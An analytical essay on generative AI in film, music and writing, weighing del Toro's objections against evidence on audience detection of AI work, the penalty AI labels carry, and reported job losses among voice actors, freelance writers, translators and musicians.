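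The usual reply to Ruimy is that del Toro was not always rich. He had to fight for the money for *Pan's Labyrinth*, and at Cannes he said that making it had been "like going against everything at all times", as TheWrap reports. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks he was handed his resources, but it doesn't show that others should have to struggle as he did. It also won't persuade a student in Dharavi, for whom that film's budget, though much smaller than $100 million, is just as far out of reach.

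A better reply is that the technical polish AI gives newcomers would lose its value once everyone had it. Kent Sanderson, head of the distributor Bleecker Street, told a Cannes panel that people will probably be able to make something that looks like a Marvel film in their basements within a couple of years. If so, millions of people will be able to do it, and looking like a Marvel film will no longer impress anyone. Soderbergh himself expects imperfection to become "more valuable and more interesting" once anybody can achieve technical polish. Viewers' attention and distribution would still be scarce. Soderbergh had a famous subject, a Cannes premiere and Meta's money, but he still had no distributor at the time of the festival.

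Peter Woodbridge, who runs a studio in north-west England that uses AI every day, argues in *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) that the "How" of creative work, meaning the drawing, lighting and editing, is becoming a utility like water, so the "Why", meaning taste and intent, will matter more. He writes that a teenager with a modest computer can already produce work whose surface "sits on a continuum with" what a full studio could do in 2020. That phrase promises little, since two works can sit on a continuum and still be far apart in quality. The larger idea is attractive because it would reward people for having something to say. But it assumes that the "Why" comes before the "How", whereas del Toro found out why the Pale Man should have eyes in his palms by struggling with how the monster looked.

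None of this answers the case of a student who wants to make a science-fiction film and has no crew to replace. No apprentice loses a place when she uses AI, and she couldn't make this film without it. She could make a different film with a phone and some friends, and it might be better, but a wealthy director would be presumptuous to decide that for her. The argument from access is strong for her and much weaker for Aronofsky or Soderbergh, who can raise money and know the best artists in the business. It also doesn't excuse the company that sells her the program. If that company trained it without paying anyone, illustrators, many of them no richer than she is, have subsidised her film.

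### Sound, CGI and digital cameras

Aronofsky has said that "Filmmaking has always been driven by technology", tracing this back to the Lumière brothers and Edison. The festival's director, Thierry Frémaux, made the same point jokingly. When a journalist asked him about AI the day before the opening, he replied that he had heard James Cameron used special effects in *Avatar*.

History supports them up to a point. When sound arrived in the late 1920s, cinemas dismissed thousands of musicians who had accompanied silent films. The American Federation of Musicians, which is now petitioning over AI, bought newspaper advertisements against "canned music". Audiences preferred the talkies, and the union lost. Charlie Chaplin kept making films with music but almost no speech until 1936, and two of them, *City Lights* and *Modern Times*, are among his best.

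Cinema did very well after the arrival of sound, but the musicians were right to fear for their jobs. People usually tell this story to reassure artists, though it is reassuring only about the survival of the art.

The story also differs from the present in an important way, because somebody had hired the orchestra whose recording replaced the pianist. CGI likewise needed living experts. The animator Phil Tippett was preparing to move the dinosaurs of *Jurassic Park* (1993) in stop motion when Steven Spielberg chose computer animation instead. Tippett said that he felt extinct, but the production kept him on because he knew how animals move and the computer animators had to learn it. A company can now train an AI system on decades of such animation without contacting the animators. The comparison with earlier tools leaves out this difference almost completely, since a camera is not made from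 other people's films.

Many artists seem to want AI tools and a fairer way of building them. Woodbridge cites an Adobe survey of 16,000 creators, in which 86 per cent used generative AI, and a British government consultation, in which 88 per cent of those who replied online wanted AI companies to license copyrighted work in every case. Adobe sells AI software, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer consultations, so neither figure describes the typical artist. But the two figures are compatible, because someone can find a program useful and still think its makers should have paid for the work they used.

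Digital cameras are the best precedent for the adopters' argument that AI makes film-making more accessible. They made shooting far cheaper, and Soderbergh has made whole films on iPhones. But a phone records what someone puts in front of it, so the film-maker still has to find a location and persuade an actor to stand there.

The objection that an AI system makes its own choices is harder to assess, because older tools also fill in things nobody chose. A photograph of a forest contains thousands of leaves that the photographer never arranged. But a one-line request to an AI system for a king addressing Parliament returns a face, a costume, lighting and a camera angle, all of which people used to decide. A patient user can still change any of them. So "it's just a tool" fairly describes how some careful people use AI, but it poorly describes what AI does for people who accept the first result.

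Laverty's question about ownership also has a precedent, because Hollywood has depended on one powerful supplier before. In the 1930s and 1940s, Technicolor leased its special cameras to the studios instead of selling them, and sent its own consultants to supervise the colour. The consultants had firm opinions about costumes and sets, but Technicolor didn't supply the actors, as AI companies could.

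## Whether audiences can tell AI work from human work, and whether they care

Researchers can come close to testing del Toro's claim that people "intrinsically know when you've made an effort." In some experiments, they show people unlabeled human and AI work and ask which is which. In others, they tell people whether a human or an AI made a work, sometimes falsely, and see whether that changes how much people like it. Someone who can't tell the difference can still care who or what made the work, just as a collector who can't spot a forged painting still wants a real one.

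### Pictures and video

In the largest picture test, the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures in the autumn of 2024, 24 by human artists and 26 from image generators, and more than 11,000 people guessed which were which. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers in *Beauty Is Human*. People were right 60.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. They mistook 42 per cent of the AI pictures for human work and 37 per cent of the human pictures for AI.

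Those AI pictures had some human help, since people who make AI art submitted them and the organiser removed any with malformed hands or garbled text. Other AI pictures can be much easier to spot. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports that 1,664 people averaged 85 per cent accuracy in telling portraits made by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 from real photographs. Two thirds of the portraits were AI-generated, so anyone who answered "AI" every time might have scored about 67 per cent, still far below 85. Perhaps generated portraits share a recognisable look that a varied set of paintings and illustrations lacks.

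Video is closer to del Toro's trade. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 American adults watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half real and half generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. They were right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On average they had predicted their own scores quite well, but they tended to overestimate how good they were compared with other people.

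In *Synthetic Realities* (2025), Sarfraz, Karim and Kim asked 87 viewers to judge whether 36 silent clips, each about ten seconds long and some in the style of films, were made by AI. The viewers were right 60 per cent of the time, and their accuracy depended heavily on how the AI clips were made. They identified 79 per cent of those that the program LTX Video had animated from a still picture, but only 43 per cent of those that Veo 3 had generated from a written description. They identified 55 per cent of Veo's film-like clips, though there were only two of these.

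These tests used silent ten-second clips, so they may understate what a cinema audience would notice. A feature film gives a program many more chances to make a mistake, such as moving a scar from one cheek to the other. But people in a cinema aren't usually looking for mistakes, and Veo 3 and Sora 2 date from 2025, so newer systems may make fewer of them.

### Songs

The often-repeated claim that 97 per cent of people can't tell AI music from human music comes from a survey that the streaming service Deezer (2025) commissioned from the polling company Ipsos. The 9,000 respondents, in eight countries, heard three tracks, two of them AI-generated, and had to say which were which. Anyone who got even one track wrong counted as a failure, O'Brien explains in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*.

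Only 3 per cent of respondents identified all three tracks correctly, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected from random guessing. Unless many declined to guess, these particular tracks probably misled them. The human-made track came from a 1970 album by the British rock band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). O'Brien played the same tracks to ten people, who were right 43 per cent of the time. Several said that one song sounded so obviously like AI that they suspected a trap and guessed it was real. The survey is good evidence that AI can fool people with a rock song, but three tracks are too few to establish how often it does so.

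Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Echoes of Humanity*. They paired songs that users of the AI music program Suno had posted on Reddit with songs by independent musicians, and kept only the 308 listeners who had passed an attention check and knew none of the songs. When the pairs were random, listeners who picked out one song as AI were right 53 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. When the paired songs sounded alike, they were right 66 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent when the songs had lyrics. Presumably the oddities of a synthetic voice are easier to hear when the rest of the song is much the same. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did people who already knew about AI music.

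Musical training didn't help people much in telling AI melodies from human ones when there was no voice or band to listen to. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, played 18 melodies to 71 people with music training. A human composer wrote some, a small program trained on that composer's songs generated others, and the composer revised the program's output for the rest. Listeners had three possible answers, so guessing would be right a third of the time. They identified 45 per cent of the human melodies and scored close to chance on the other two kinds.

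### Stories, and the effort in them

The evidence on writing is older and shows people doing even worse. According to the summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), readers scored between 50 and 52 per cent on AI-written personal profiles in six experiments with 4,600 people, and training raised scores on text from GPT-3, an early system, only to about 55 per cent. The exception is people who use AI for their own writing every day. They identify AI non-fiction with high accuracy and can point to the phrases that gave it away.

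These tests all measure whether people can spot AI, but del Toro was talking about effort. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) comes closer to his claim. In the study, 254 Americans each read one of two 200-word stories by the AI system Claude 3.7 Sonnet and guessed how long the author had spent writing and refining it. Some readers saw a human author's name, some saw that the author was an AI, and some saw no author. The typical guess was 148 minutes when the author was supposedly human, 6 minutes when it was an AI, and 75 minutes when no author was shown.

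Readers who saw only the text thought it had taken more than an hour of work, though nobody had done that work. Every group read the same text, but their estimates changed enormously with the name above it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people sense effort in the work itself. This is only one experiment with very short stories, and a hand-built monster may show its labour more plainly than a paragraph about fireflies does. But the result is what one would expect if people mostly infer effort from what they know about the maker.

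People also seem to judge whether a picture is human-made by how much they enjoy it. In the blog's picture test, people named a favourite after judging all the pictures. Chen and colleagues found that people believed their own favourite was human-made 77 per cent of the time, while everyone else believed this of the same pictures 55 per cent of the time. The gap was almost the same whether the favourite was made by AI or by a human. Among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI picture as their favourite, and four fifths of those had marked it as human.

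There are at least two explanations. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may assume that a person must have made anything so moving. The order of the questions doesn't settle which is right. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before judging who wrote them. People again tended to guess "human" for poems they had rated higher, even when ChatGPT 3.5 had written them. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) gives a small example from music, in which 32 of the 34 people who preferred the AI's calm track thought a human had composed it.

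Either explanation is awkward for del Toro, because a viewer who says she can sense that a person made a film may only mean that she likes it.

### Trained eyes

Readers trained in creative writing give del Toro more support. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared the preferences of 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing with those of 516 other college-educated readers. Each judged pairs of passages, one by a skilled human writer and one by an AI following a prompt. The trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, by odds of six or eight to one. The others had no clear preference on style and favoured the AI on quality. The trained readers also agreed with one another much more than the others did, which suggests they had learned to look for the same things.

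This counts against "intrinsically", but it fits del Toro's warning about image illiteracy, because people who have to learn to see craft can fail to learn it. It also fits his argument about apprenticeship, since the people best able to judge the work had trained in doing it. But the support is limited because, as the paper's title says, readers preferred the AI to expert writers once its training included copyrighted books. That result also weakens any company's claim that it doesn't need the books.

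None of this affects del Toro's argument about discovery, because whether an audience can tell how the Pale Man came to be faceless has no bearing on whether del Toro could have thought of that design in a morning.

### What a label does

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran the largest set of labelling experiments. Their 16 experiments involved 27,491 people, most of whom read poems or stories by ChatGPT (Dolan, 2026, *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*). They told some readers that a machine had written the text and others that a person had. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2 per cent on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

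*The authenticity penalty*, a magazine summary, reports a significant drop in ratings in 14 of the 16 experiments and an average effect (Cohen's d) of 0.24, which means the gap between the two groups was about a quarter of the usual spread in people's ratings. In a random pair with one reader from each group, the one who saw the human label would give the higher rating about 57% of the time. The difference is real, but a reader's own taste affects their rating far more than the label does.

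The researchers tried to remove the penalty by changing the tone and the characters, giving the AI a name and a gender, and telling readers about its impressive abilities, but nothing reliably worked. Of the explanations they measured, the best was authenticity, as readers found text less genuine when they believed a machine had written it. Raj stressed that the experiments did not measure how good AI writing is, because every reader in a comparison saw the same words.

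The pattern is similar for pictures. In *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), the psychologist Alwin de Rooij pooled experiments published between 2017 and 2024. Labelling a picture as AI-made had a small negative effect on how much people liked it or found it beautiful, and a moderate one on how much meaning and skill they saw in it. In one experiment, reported in *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*, viewers' average impression of a set of artworks was 5.12 when they thought people had made them and 4.47 when they thought AI had. Viewers who believed the artists were human also found the works more sincere and more moving.

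Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, played short piano pieces to 300 people and asked whether they had imagined a story while listening. People imagined one 57 per cent of the time when the piece was labelled "Composer: Human" and 50 per cent of the time when it was labelled "Composer: AI". The actual composer, either Mozart or a program called AIVA, made no difference. People seem to put slightly less effort into listening when they think nobody is trying to tell them anything.

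Not every experiment finds a penalty. Todasco and Cesare's readers rated the story 4.72 out of 7 when it was credited to a human and 4.52 when it was credited to AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Their study was too small to detect an effect of the size Raj and his colleagues found, so the two results don't really conflict. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review, reports that an AI label reduced liking for classical pieces but not consistently for electronic ones, perhaps because listeners don't expect electronic music to sound handmade. *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* reports that an AI label made video clips seem less authentic but didn't directly make viewers less willing to share them.

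### Getting used to AI, and using it as a tool

Film-makers who use AI can hope that the penalty will go away, because people may get used to the technology, as they did to photography, or may mind it less when an artist remains in charge.

Some evidence suggests that people will get used to AI work. In *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026), de Rooij says that the penalty for AI work was much weaker among younger people and that resistance to AI "may be transitional rather than permanent". Todasco and Cesare found that readers who already felt positive about AI were about as willing to recommend a story credited to AI as one credited to a person. But Raj and his colleagues saw no decline in the penalty between March 2023 and June 2024, even as ChatGPT became widely known. The question is still open, because sixteen months is a short time and younger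 people may differ from older people in ways other than familiarity with AI.

There is less support for the hope that audiences will accept AI work if artists are in charge. When Raj and his colleagues told readers that a person had written a story using AI as a tool, the readers marked it down just as much as when they were told that AI had written it alone. This happened even with prize-winning stories written entirely by people. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that the bias also persisted with pictures when AI was only an aid. These audiences did not treat AI as a tool like any other, though Peter Jackson may be right that it is one.

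De Rooij fairly objects that many studies present AI as an independent artist, which rarely matches how artists use it. An "AI" label also doesn't distinguish between writing a story and tidying its grammar. Film audiences may be more forgiving of small uses, as they apparently were of the effects in *Young Washington*. Still, a director probably can't count on the word "tool" to reassure people.

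The penalty is both useful and a problem for the unions and campaigns. It shows that people want the information that labels would give them, and 80 per cent of Deezer's respondents said that fully AI-generated music should be labelled. But a label that lowers an audience's goodwill by 6 per cent is also a reason not to disclose the use of AI. In the Deezer survey, 73 per cent thought it unethical for AI companies to use copyrighted material to generate new music without the original artist's clear approval. That doesn't show that approval would remove the penalty, because the labels in these experiments didn't indicate whether anyone had asked or paid the artists whose work trained the system.

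People who never used AI can also face the penalty. Wu and Holmes's listeners imagined fewer stories while hearing real Mozart when it was labeled as a machine's work, and people taking the picture test mistook more than a third of the human works for AI. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech readers found poems much less imaginative if they believed AI had written them, though they rated the actual AI poems about as highly as the human ones, or higher. Some Amazon reviewers now accuse books of being AI-generated, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* does not establish how often they are right. Artists who work by hand therefore have a growing reason to say so, as del Toro does at nearly every opportunity.

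### What people pay

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of those surveyed said they would pay more for human work than for the AI equivalent. The share who would actually do so may be lower, because saying so doesn't commit anyone to paying and makes a person sound nice.

*AI Bias for Creative Writing*, by Abel and Johnson, measured how much money or work people would give to finish a short story. The 654 participants received part of the story, labeled as either human or AI work. The AI label lowered their opinion of the story, as such labels usually do, but it did not change how much they would pay, how much they would work or how long they spent reading.

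The result was different for songs. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with pop and electronic dance music. Listeners who didn't know the source said they were more likely to replay the AI songs than the human ones. Telling listeners that a song was made by AI reduced both their wish to hear it again and the amount they would pay for it, mainly among pop fans. This may be because pop fans are interested in the singer as well as the song, and an AI song has no singer whose life they can follow.

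The two experiments suggest that del Toro can't rely on ticket buyers to defend handmade films, though they can't settle what happens at the box office. A producer who saves a third of the budget and loses a few per cent of the audience has made money, and that financial incentive threatens his side much more than any single bad AI film helps it.

### AI on the charts

Openly AI-made music has had some successes. DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025) reports that "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's country digital song chart in November 2025. Xania Monet, an AI singer with gospel and R&B hits, got a $3 million record deal. The Velvet Sundown had a million monthly listeners on Spotify before admitting to being a "synthetic music project".

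These cases are weaker evidence than the headlines imply. The country chart counts paid downloads, which few people buy any more, so a song can top it without a huge following. The Velvet Sundown gained much of its audience before it was open about using AI, and some later listeners were presumably just curious. In the Deezer survey, two thirds of people who stream music said they would try a fully AI-generated song at least once out of curiosity, while 40 per cent said they would skip one without listening.

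Total listening is more revealing. In November 2025, AI tracks made up 34 per cent of the music arriving at Deezer each day but only about 0.5 per cent of streams, and the company judged up to 70 per cent of those streams to be fraudulent, with the listening faked to collect royalties. By July 2026, according to BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere*, AI tracks were more than half of all uploads. But Deezer also removes AI tracks from its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so listeners have to look for them, and most human songs would do badly under those conditions too.

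There is less evidence about films and series. Critics disliked Aronofsky's series about 1776 and the AI parts of Soderbergh's Lennon film, but they knew which parts were AI, and the labelling experiments suggest that this alone would have lowered their opinion somewhat. However, a penalty of 6 per cent would make a good review only slightly worse. It doesn't explain words like "slop", so the critics were probably reacting mostly to what they saw on the screen.

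### Screensavers

Del Toro's remark about "screensavers" in September 2024 was out of date for still pictures almost as he said it. In the blog's test that autumn, the picture that most people chose as their favourite was an AI-generated riverside café. AI pictures made up 52 per cent of the set and 56 per cent of the favourites. *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* reports that viewers who saw no labels preferred AI pictures to human paintings in a similar style. The remark was out of date for short video clips by 2025, when viewers mistook more than half of Veo 3's clips for real footage.

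Del Toro's test was whether the work could make people cry over a lost son or mother. The nearest evidence comes from music. In *A study on the emotional accuracy of generative AI music*, listeners recognised rage, ecstasy and terror more reliably in human compositions than in Suno's. Grief was the only emotion with no significant difference. In *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media*, people watched the same videos with human or AI soundtracks. They found the AI music more arousing, and their pupils widened more, though the researchers thought this might mean only that unfamiliar music takes more effort to follow.

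Recognising that a tune is sad is very different from weeping at it, and none of these experiments asked people to care about a character for two hours. The "screensaver" criticism still has some force when it comes to moving an audience. Soderbergh's dissolving roses are quite close to a screensaver, even though he is an Oscar-winning director and had help from Meta's engineers.

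## Whether AI is replacing actors, writers and musicians

Freelance writers, translators and illustrators have already lost work to AI, as have some voice actors. There is much less evidence that screen actors, screenwriters and recording musicians have. In Deezer's 2026 survey, for which Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in eight countries, 69 per cent thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods. That shows how worried people are, but music listeners have no special knowledge of what session players earn.

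AI's effect on film work is particularly hard to judge because the work was already shrinking for other reasons. Streaming companies had cut back on new series, two strikes stopped production for months in 2023, and producers kept moving shoots to places with lower costs and better tax breaks. A set painter who is out of work in Los Angeles may have lost her job because a shoot moved to Budapest, not because of AI.

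### Tilly Norwood

Tilly Norwood is the best-known synthetic performer, a character that a company generates with AI and presents as an actor or musician without modelling it on one identifiable person. The British studio Particle6 made some 2,000 versions before its founder, the former actor Eline van der Velden, unveiled the character in 2025, according to CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*. At the launch at the Zurich Film Festival that September, the company announced that talent agencies were already discussing representation, Woodbridge and O'Hare report. Within two days, SAG-AFTRA replied that Norwood was "not an actor" but a character generated by a computer program trained on the work of "countless professional performers".

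Despite the agencies' interest, nobody had cast Norwood in a film by July 2026, according to CP24's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026), a Reuters report. Particle6, which created Norwood, then gave her the lead in its own film, *Misaligned*. *Particle6 announces feature starring AI character* (Considine, 2026) summarises the plot, in which an AI being becomes famous and then ashamed that she was built from the whole of humanity, a fairly cheeky use of the union's complaint. The film was in early development in July. *Tilly Norwood studio adds Head of Character, Scripted Producer* (Creamer, 2026) still lists it as upcoming on 1 December, along with *Storm Dogs*, which Rob Minkoff, co-director of *The Lion King*, has joined to develop.

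The project has so far created jobs. Van der Velden says her team has grown six-fold in just over a year, and it had more than 30 people by July. The new head of character is Jeremiah Krage, who played Tinky Winky in *Teletubbies* and helped develop Norwood's voice and conversation. "Good AI characters need more performance skill, not less," he said. Krage and van der Velden have a commercial interest in the project, but the hiring supports their claims.

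But these jobs aren't the ones that actors fear losing. Krage works on how a character speaks, while the young woman who might have played the lead in *Misaligned* gets no work. Van der Velden said she still needed creative producers, AI film-makers and account managers. Her company does promise to use real actors in its hybrid productions. *Misaligned* might never have existed without Norwood, so even its lead role is hard to call a loss. Synthetic performers may replace film actors one day, as Shekhar Kapur predicts, but Norwood's first year is no evidence that they have begun to.

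### Val Kilmer's part

A living person could have played the role given to an AI recreation of Val Kilmer. Kilmer had agreed to appear in *As Deep as the Grave*, a film about two archaeologists in the 1920s, but was too ill to shoot his scenes and died in 2025, aged 65. ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026) reports that his estate approved the use of generative AI to put him in the film, supplied materials and received payment. The producers released a clip in early December 2026 and plan to release the film in 2027.

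When an actor drops out, a production normally hires another, so some actor in his fifties or sixties has probably missed a job and will never know it. The estate's consent doesn't help him. He might have been younger, because The A.V. Club's *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"* (2026) notes that the recreated Kilmer looks notably younger than the real one was when he died.

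The film's producer, John Voorhees, called it a first step towards a future "we're all going to have to contend with as actors". His brother Coerte, the director, compared it to *Avatar* and *Star Wars*. But effects artists had already recreated a dead actor in *Rogue One* (2016), putting Peter Cushing's face on a living actor, Guy Henry. Ten years later, such a recreation is still unusual enough to make the news. Only a few dead actors are famous enough to justify the effort, and their estates want money. A living actor probably lost a part in this film, but the widespread casting of dead stars is still only a prediction.

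### Voices and crowds

Voice actors are easier to replace because a client needs only the sound. In a 2026 survey by the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), an American non-profit, 21 per cent said they had knowingly lost work to synthetic voices. That was up six points from 2025, according to NAVA's *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* (2026), whose headline seems to use the 2025 figure.

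The survey's sample is weak. NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2026) reports that 1,379 people responded between 22 January and 22 February, after seeing posts on social media and in voice-over groups or hearing from the association, which has about 4,000 contacts. Actors whom AI has hurt have more reason to answer. NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2025) reports 1,305 responses gathered in much the same way, so the two years are roughly comparable. The rise is too big to be chance, but if the question covers any job ever lost to AI, the total can keep rising even when new losses are slowing.

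NAVA lists how actors "knowingly" lost work to AI. Some clients told them that a synthetic voice was replacing them because it was faster and cheaper. Other clients stopped calling, which could also mean that they had no money or had found a cheaper human. Some actors heard a synthetic version of their own voice in use. What clients told actors establishes that AI has taken some voice work, but the survey doesn't establish that a fifth of the profession has lost work to it, or measure how much income was lost.

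Individual cases suggest that voice acting jobs are among the first to go. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) reports that an actor from a well-known game found that the released version used an AI voice for "pick-ups", the short extra lines that actors normally come back to record. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Causes Economic Harm to Chinese Voice Actors* (2026) lists several cases of cloned voices and lost contracts in China, though the summary is AI-generated and gives no total.

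AI companies also hire actors. 404 Media's *Voiceover Artists Weigh the 'Faustian Bargain' of Lending Their Talents to AI* describes a job listing that offered up to $80,000 for 19 hours of work, while a national advertising campaign for a big brand might pay $6,000. But a company that hires an actor for 19 hours may never need her again, and it may use the recordings to build a product that competes with her colleagues.

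Background actors have feared replacement since the 2023 dispute over scanning, but it is less clear whether AI is replacing them. Film-makers were using software to fill crowds long before generative AI. Peter Jackson's *The Lord of the Rings* used a program that gave thousands of digital soldiers their own simple behaviour. Generative AI makes this cheaper, so smaller productions can afford it and background actors will probably lose more work, though no one knows how much.

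### Screenwriters and freelance writers

Screenwriters have lost work, but their replacement by AI is still a prediction. The Writers Guild of America West counted 1,819 television writing jobs among its members in the 2023–24 season, 42 per cent fewer than in the season before. This was the first full season after ChatGPT appeared, but writers were also on strike for nearly five months of 2023, and streaming companies were ordering fewer series. Either of these explains the drop much better than AI does, because the chatbots of 2023 were poor at writing scripts.

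AI is more likely to replace the work around a script early on, such as giving feedback. Alan Pao, who runs NewHollywood.com, told TheWrap that he is testing a screenwriting program that mostly gives him feedback on his writing. Studios and agencies pay script readers to do this, and the job is a common first one for aspiring screenwriters.

The best measurements come from online freelance platforms, which keep records of every job that clients post. Researchers compare work that ChatGPT can do, such as copywriting, with work it can't, before and after its release in November 2022. If high interest rates lead clients to cut all their spending, both kinds of work shrink, so the comparison removes that shared fall and leaves the extra drop in the work that AI can do.

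Demirci and colleagues made this comparison using more than a million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that they found posts for automatable writing and coding fell 21 per cent compared with more manual jobs, and posts for making images fell 17 per cent. The 21 per cent figure combines writing and coding, so it doesn't show how much writers alone lost.

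Another study found a much smaller effect. Freelancers in exposed writing-related services got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month after ChatGPT's release and earned 5 per cent less, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). The two results can both be right because the larger one measures the jobs clients posted, while the smaller one measures what each freelancer received. If some freelancers leave, those who stay share the remaining jobs, so each loses less than the platform does. The review cites evidence that the number of active freelancers did fall, though more slowly than the number of writing and translation jobs.

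Translators did worse than most. The same review reports that their completed tasks and earnings fell on average after ChatGPT came out, while both rose for web developers on the platforms. A general slump wouldn't explain the web developers' gains, so AI is the best explanation.

These losses are established, but the evidence has two limits. The sharpest falls were in short-term jobs, such as writing product descriptions, and do not necessarily mean that demand for novels has fallen. The platform data also mostly describe what people did with the programs of 2022 and 2023, and today's are far better. The losses have probably grown since then, unless the freelancers who remained found work that the programs still do badly.

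Being good at the job seems to offer little protection. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which experienced, top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest, and may have done worst. Del Toro says AI gets people to the middle very fast. A client who only wants middling work then has a reason to drop an excellent writer who charges more. The paper also warns that freelancers under pressure may rely on AI to finish jobs quickly and stop learning their trade properly, though this is an argument rather than a finding.

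### What the wider job figures leave open

Most studies of the whole workforce find no clear fall in employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, and people who think these fears are exaggerated can cite them. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) examines how reassuring those findings are.

From late 2024 to mid-2026, American workers spent between 4.1 and 6.3 per cent of their working hours using generative AI. In the period Meng and Chen used for their main comparison, each hour of use saved about 0.36 of an hour, or 22 minutes. The job figures weren't precise enough to rule out the worst case, in which employers turned every saved minute into less employment. The figures were consistent with a loss of up to about 0.39 of an hour per hour of AI use, slightly more than the 0.36 in that worst case.

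The same figures are also compatible with no loss at all, so they don't show that the worst case happened. The method also assumes that workers in different occupations respond to AI in the same way, and it covers accountants and nurses as well as artists. Still, "studies find no effect" is a poor answer to a translator whose work has disappeared. Translators are such a tiny part of the workforce that half of them could lose their jobs without anyone noticing it in the national figures.

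### How much AI music people play

Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks make up more than half of its new music only on peak days.

Those tracks get between 1 and 3 per cent of plays, which is still very little but at least twice the share of a year earlier. Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate still held, people would be choosing AI music for between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of what they play. Many come across it without realising. Of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57 per cent already had at least one AI track in their libraries, although having one among hundreds doesn't show that a person's taste has changed.

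The sums are small so far. Most streaming services divide a pool of money according to plays, so every paid play of an AI track takes a little from everyone else. If AI tracks took 3 per cent of the pool, a musician who would otherwise earn €1,000 a month from streaming would lose €30. The loss would be less than €5 if the service caught and refused to pay for as much fraud as Deezer says it does. Other services may catch less fraud and may recommend AI songs that Deezer does not, so their musicians could be losing more.

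Subir Malik of Parikrama told NDTV he had heard that "something like every fifth song" on the US Spotify charts was AI-generated. This is almost certainly false. It would mean 40 AI songs in Spotify's daily US top 200. The AI act Breaking Rust made news around the world with a single chart hit, so news outlets would hardly have missed 40 at once. Deezer's listening figures also make the claim very hard to believe, even allowing for the differences between the services.

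Malik may have heard a real figure for uploads misapplied to the charts. In April 2025 Deezer reported that 18 per cent of the music uploaded to its service was AI-generated, or nearly one song in five. But most uploaded songs, whether made by humans or machines, never come close to charting.

Musicians may be losing more income from commissions than from streaming. NDTV also interviewed Subhajit Mukherjee, a Mumbai composer who works in advertising and worries about AI affecting "other people's bread and butter". An advertiser who needs 30 seconds of cheerful guitar often doesn't care who plays it, much as a client who needs a product description doesn't care who writes it. Such losses are likely, given what happened to freelance writers, but the streaming figures don't cover commissions.

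The largest figures are forecasts of possible losses. Wendel cites a study for CISAC, the international body for collecting societies, that put nearly 25 per cent of creators' revenue "at risk" by 2028, or as much as €4 billion. CISAC's members collect royalties, so they have an interest in showing how much is at stake.

Paying musicians for training data, the usual remedy, might not save their work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) sets out a theoretical model in which creators earn a share of AI sales. As the AI improves, they sell less of their own work but can still end up better off because they are paid for training data. Payment also shifts demand further towards AI content, which leaves consumers worse off. The effect persists if the AI takes a moderate amount of prompting to use, but if it takes enough effort, people go back to buying from the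 creators. The model does not measure any real market, but it is a useful warning to the unions that musicians can earn more while making less music.

### Animators and effects crews

Del Toro worries most about the people who learn their craft on film crews, and AI's effect on them is the hardest to measure. The best-known figure is a forecast by the consultancy CVL Economics, which surveyed 300 entertainment executives and managers in 2024 for sponsors that included the Animation Guild, the union for Hollywood animators. Three quarters said generative AI had already helped their divisions cut or merge jobs, and CVL estimated that it would affect about 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years. An affected job does not necessarily disappear, and executives who have just bought new software tend to overestimate what it will do.

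The biggest collapse in the business, that of the Technicolor group, had causes other than AI. The group, which owned the effects companies MPC and The Mill, ran out of money in February 2025, and thousands of people lost their jobs or feared they would. Its management blamed the slow recovery from the pandemic, an expensive corporate break-up and the drop in orders after the writers' strike. AI may still make it harder for those people to find new jobs.

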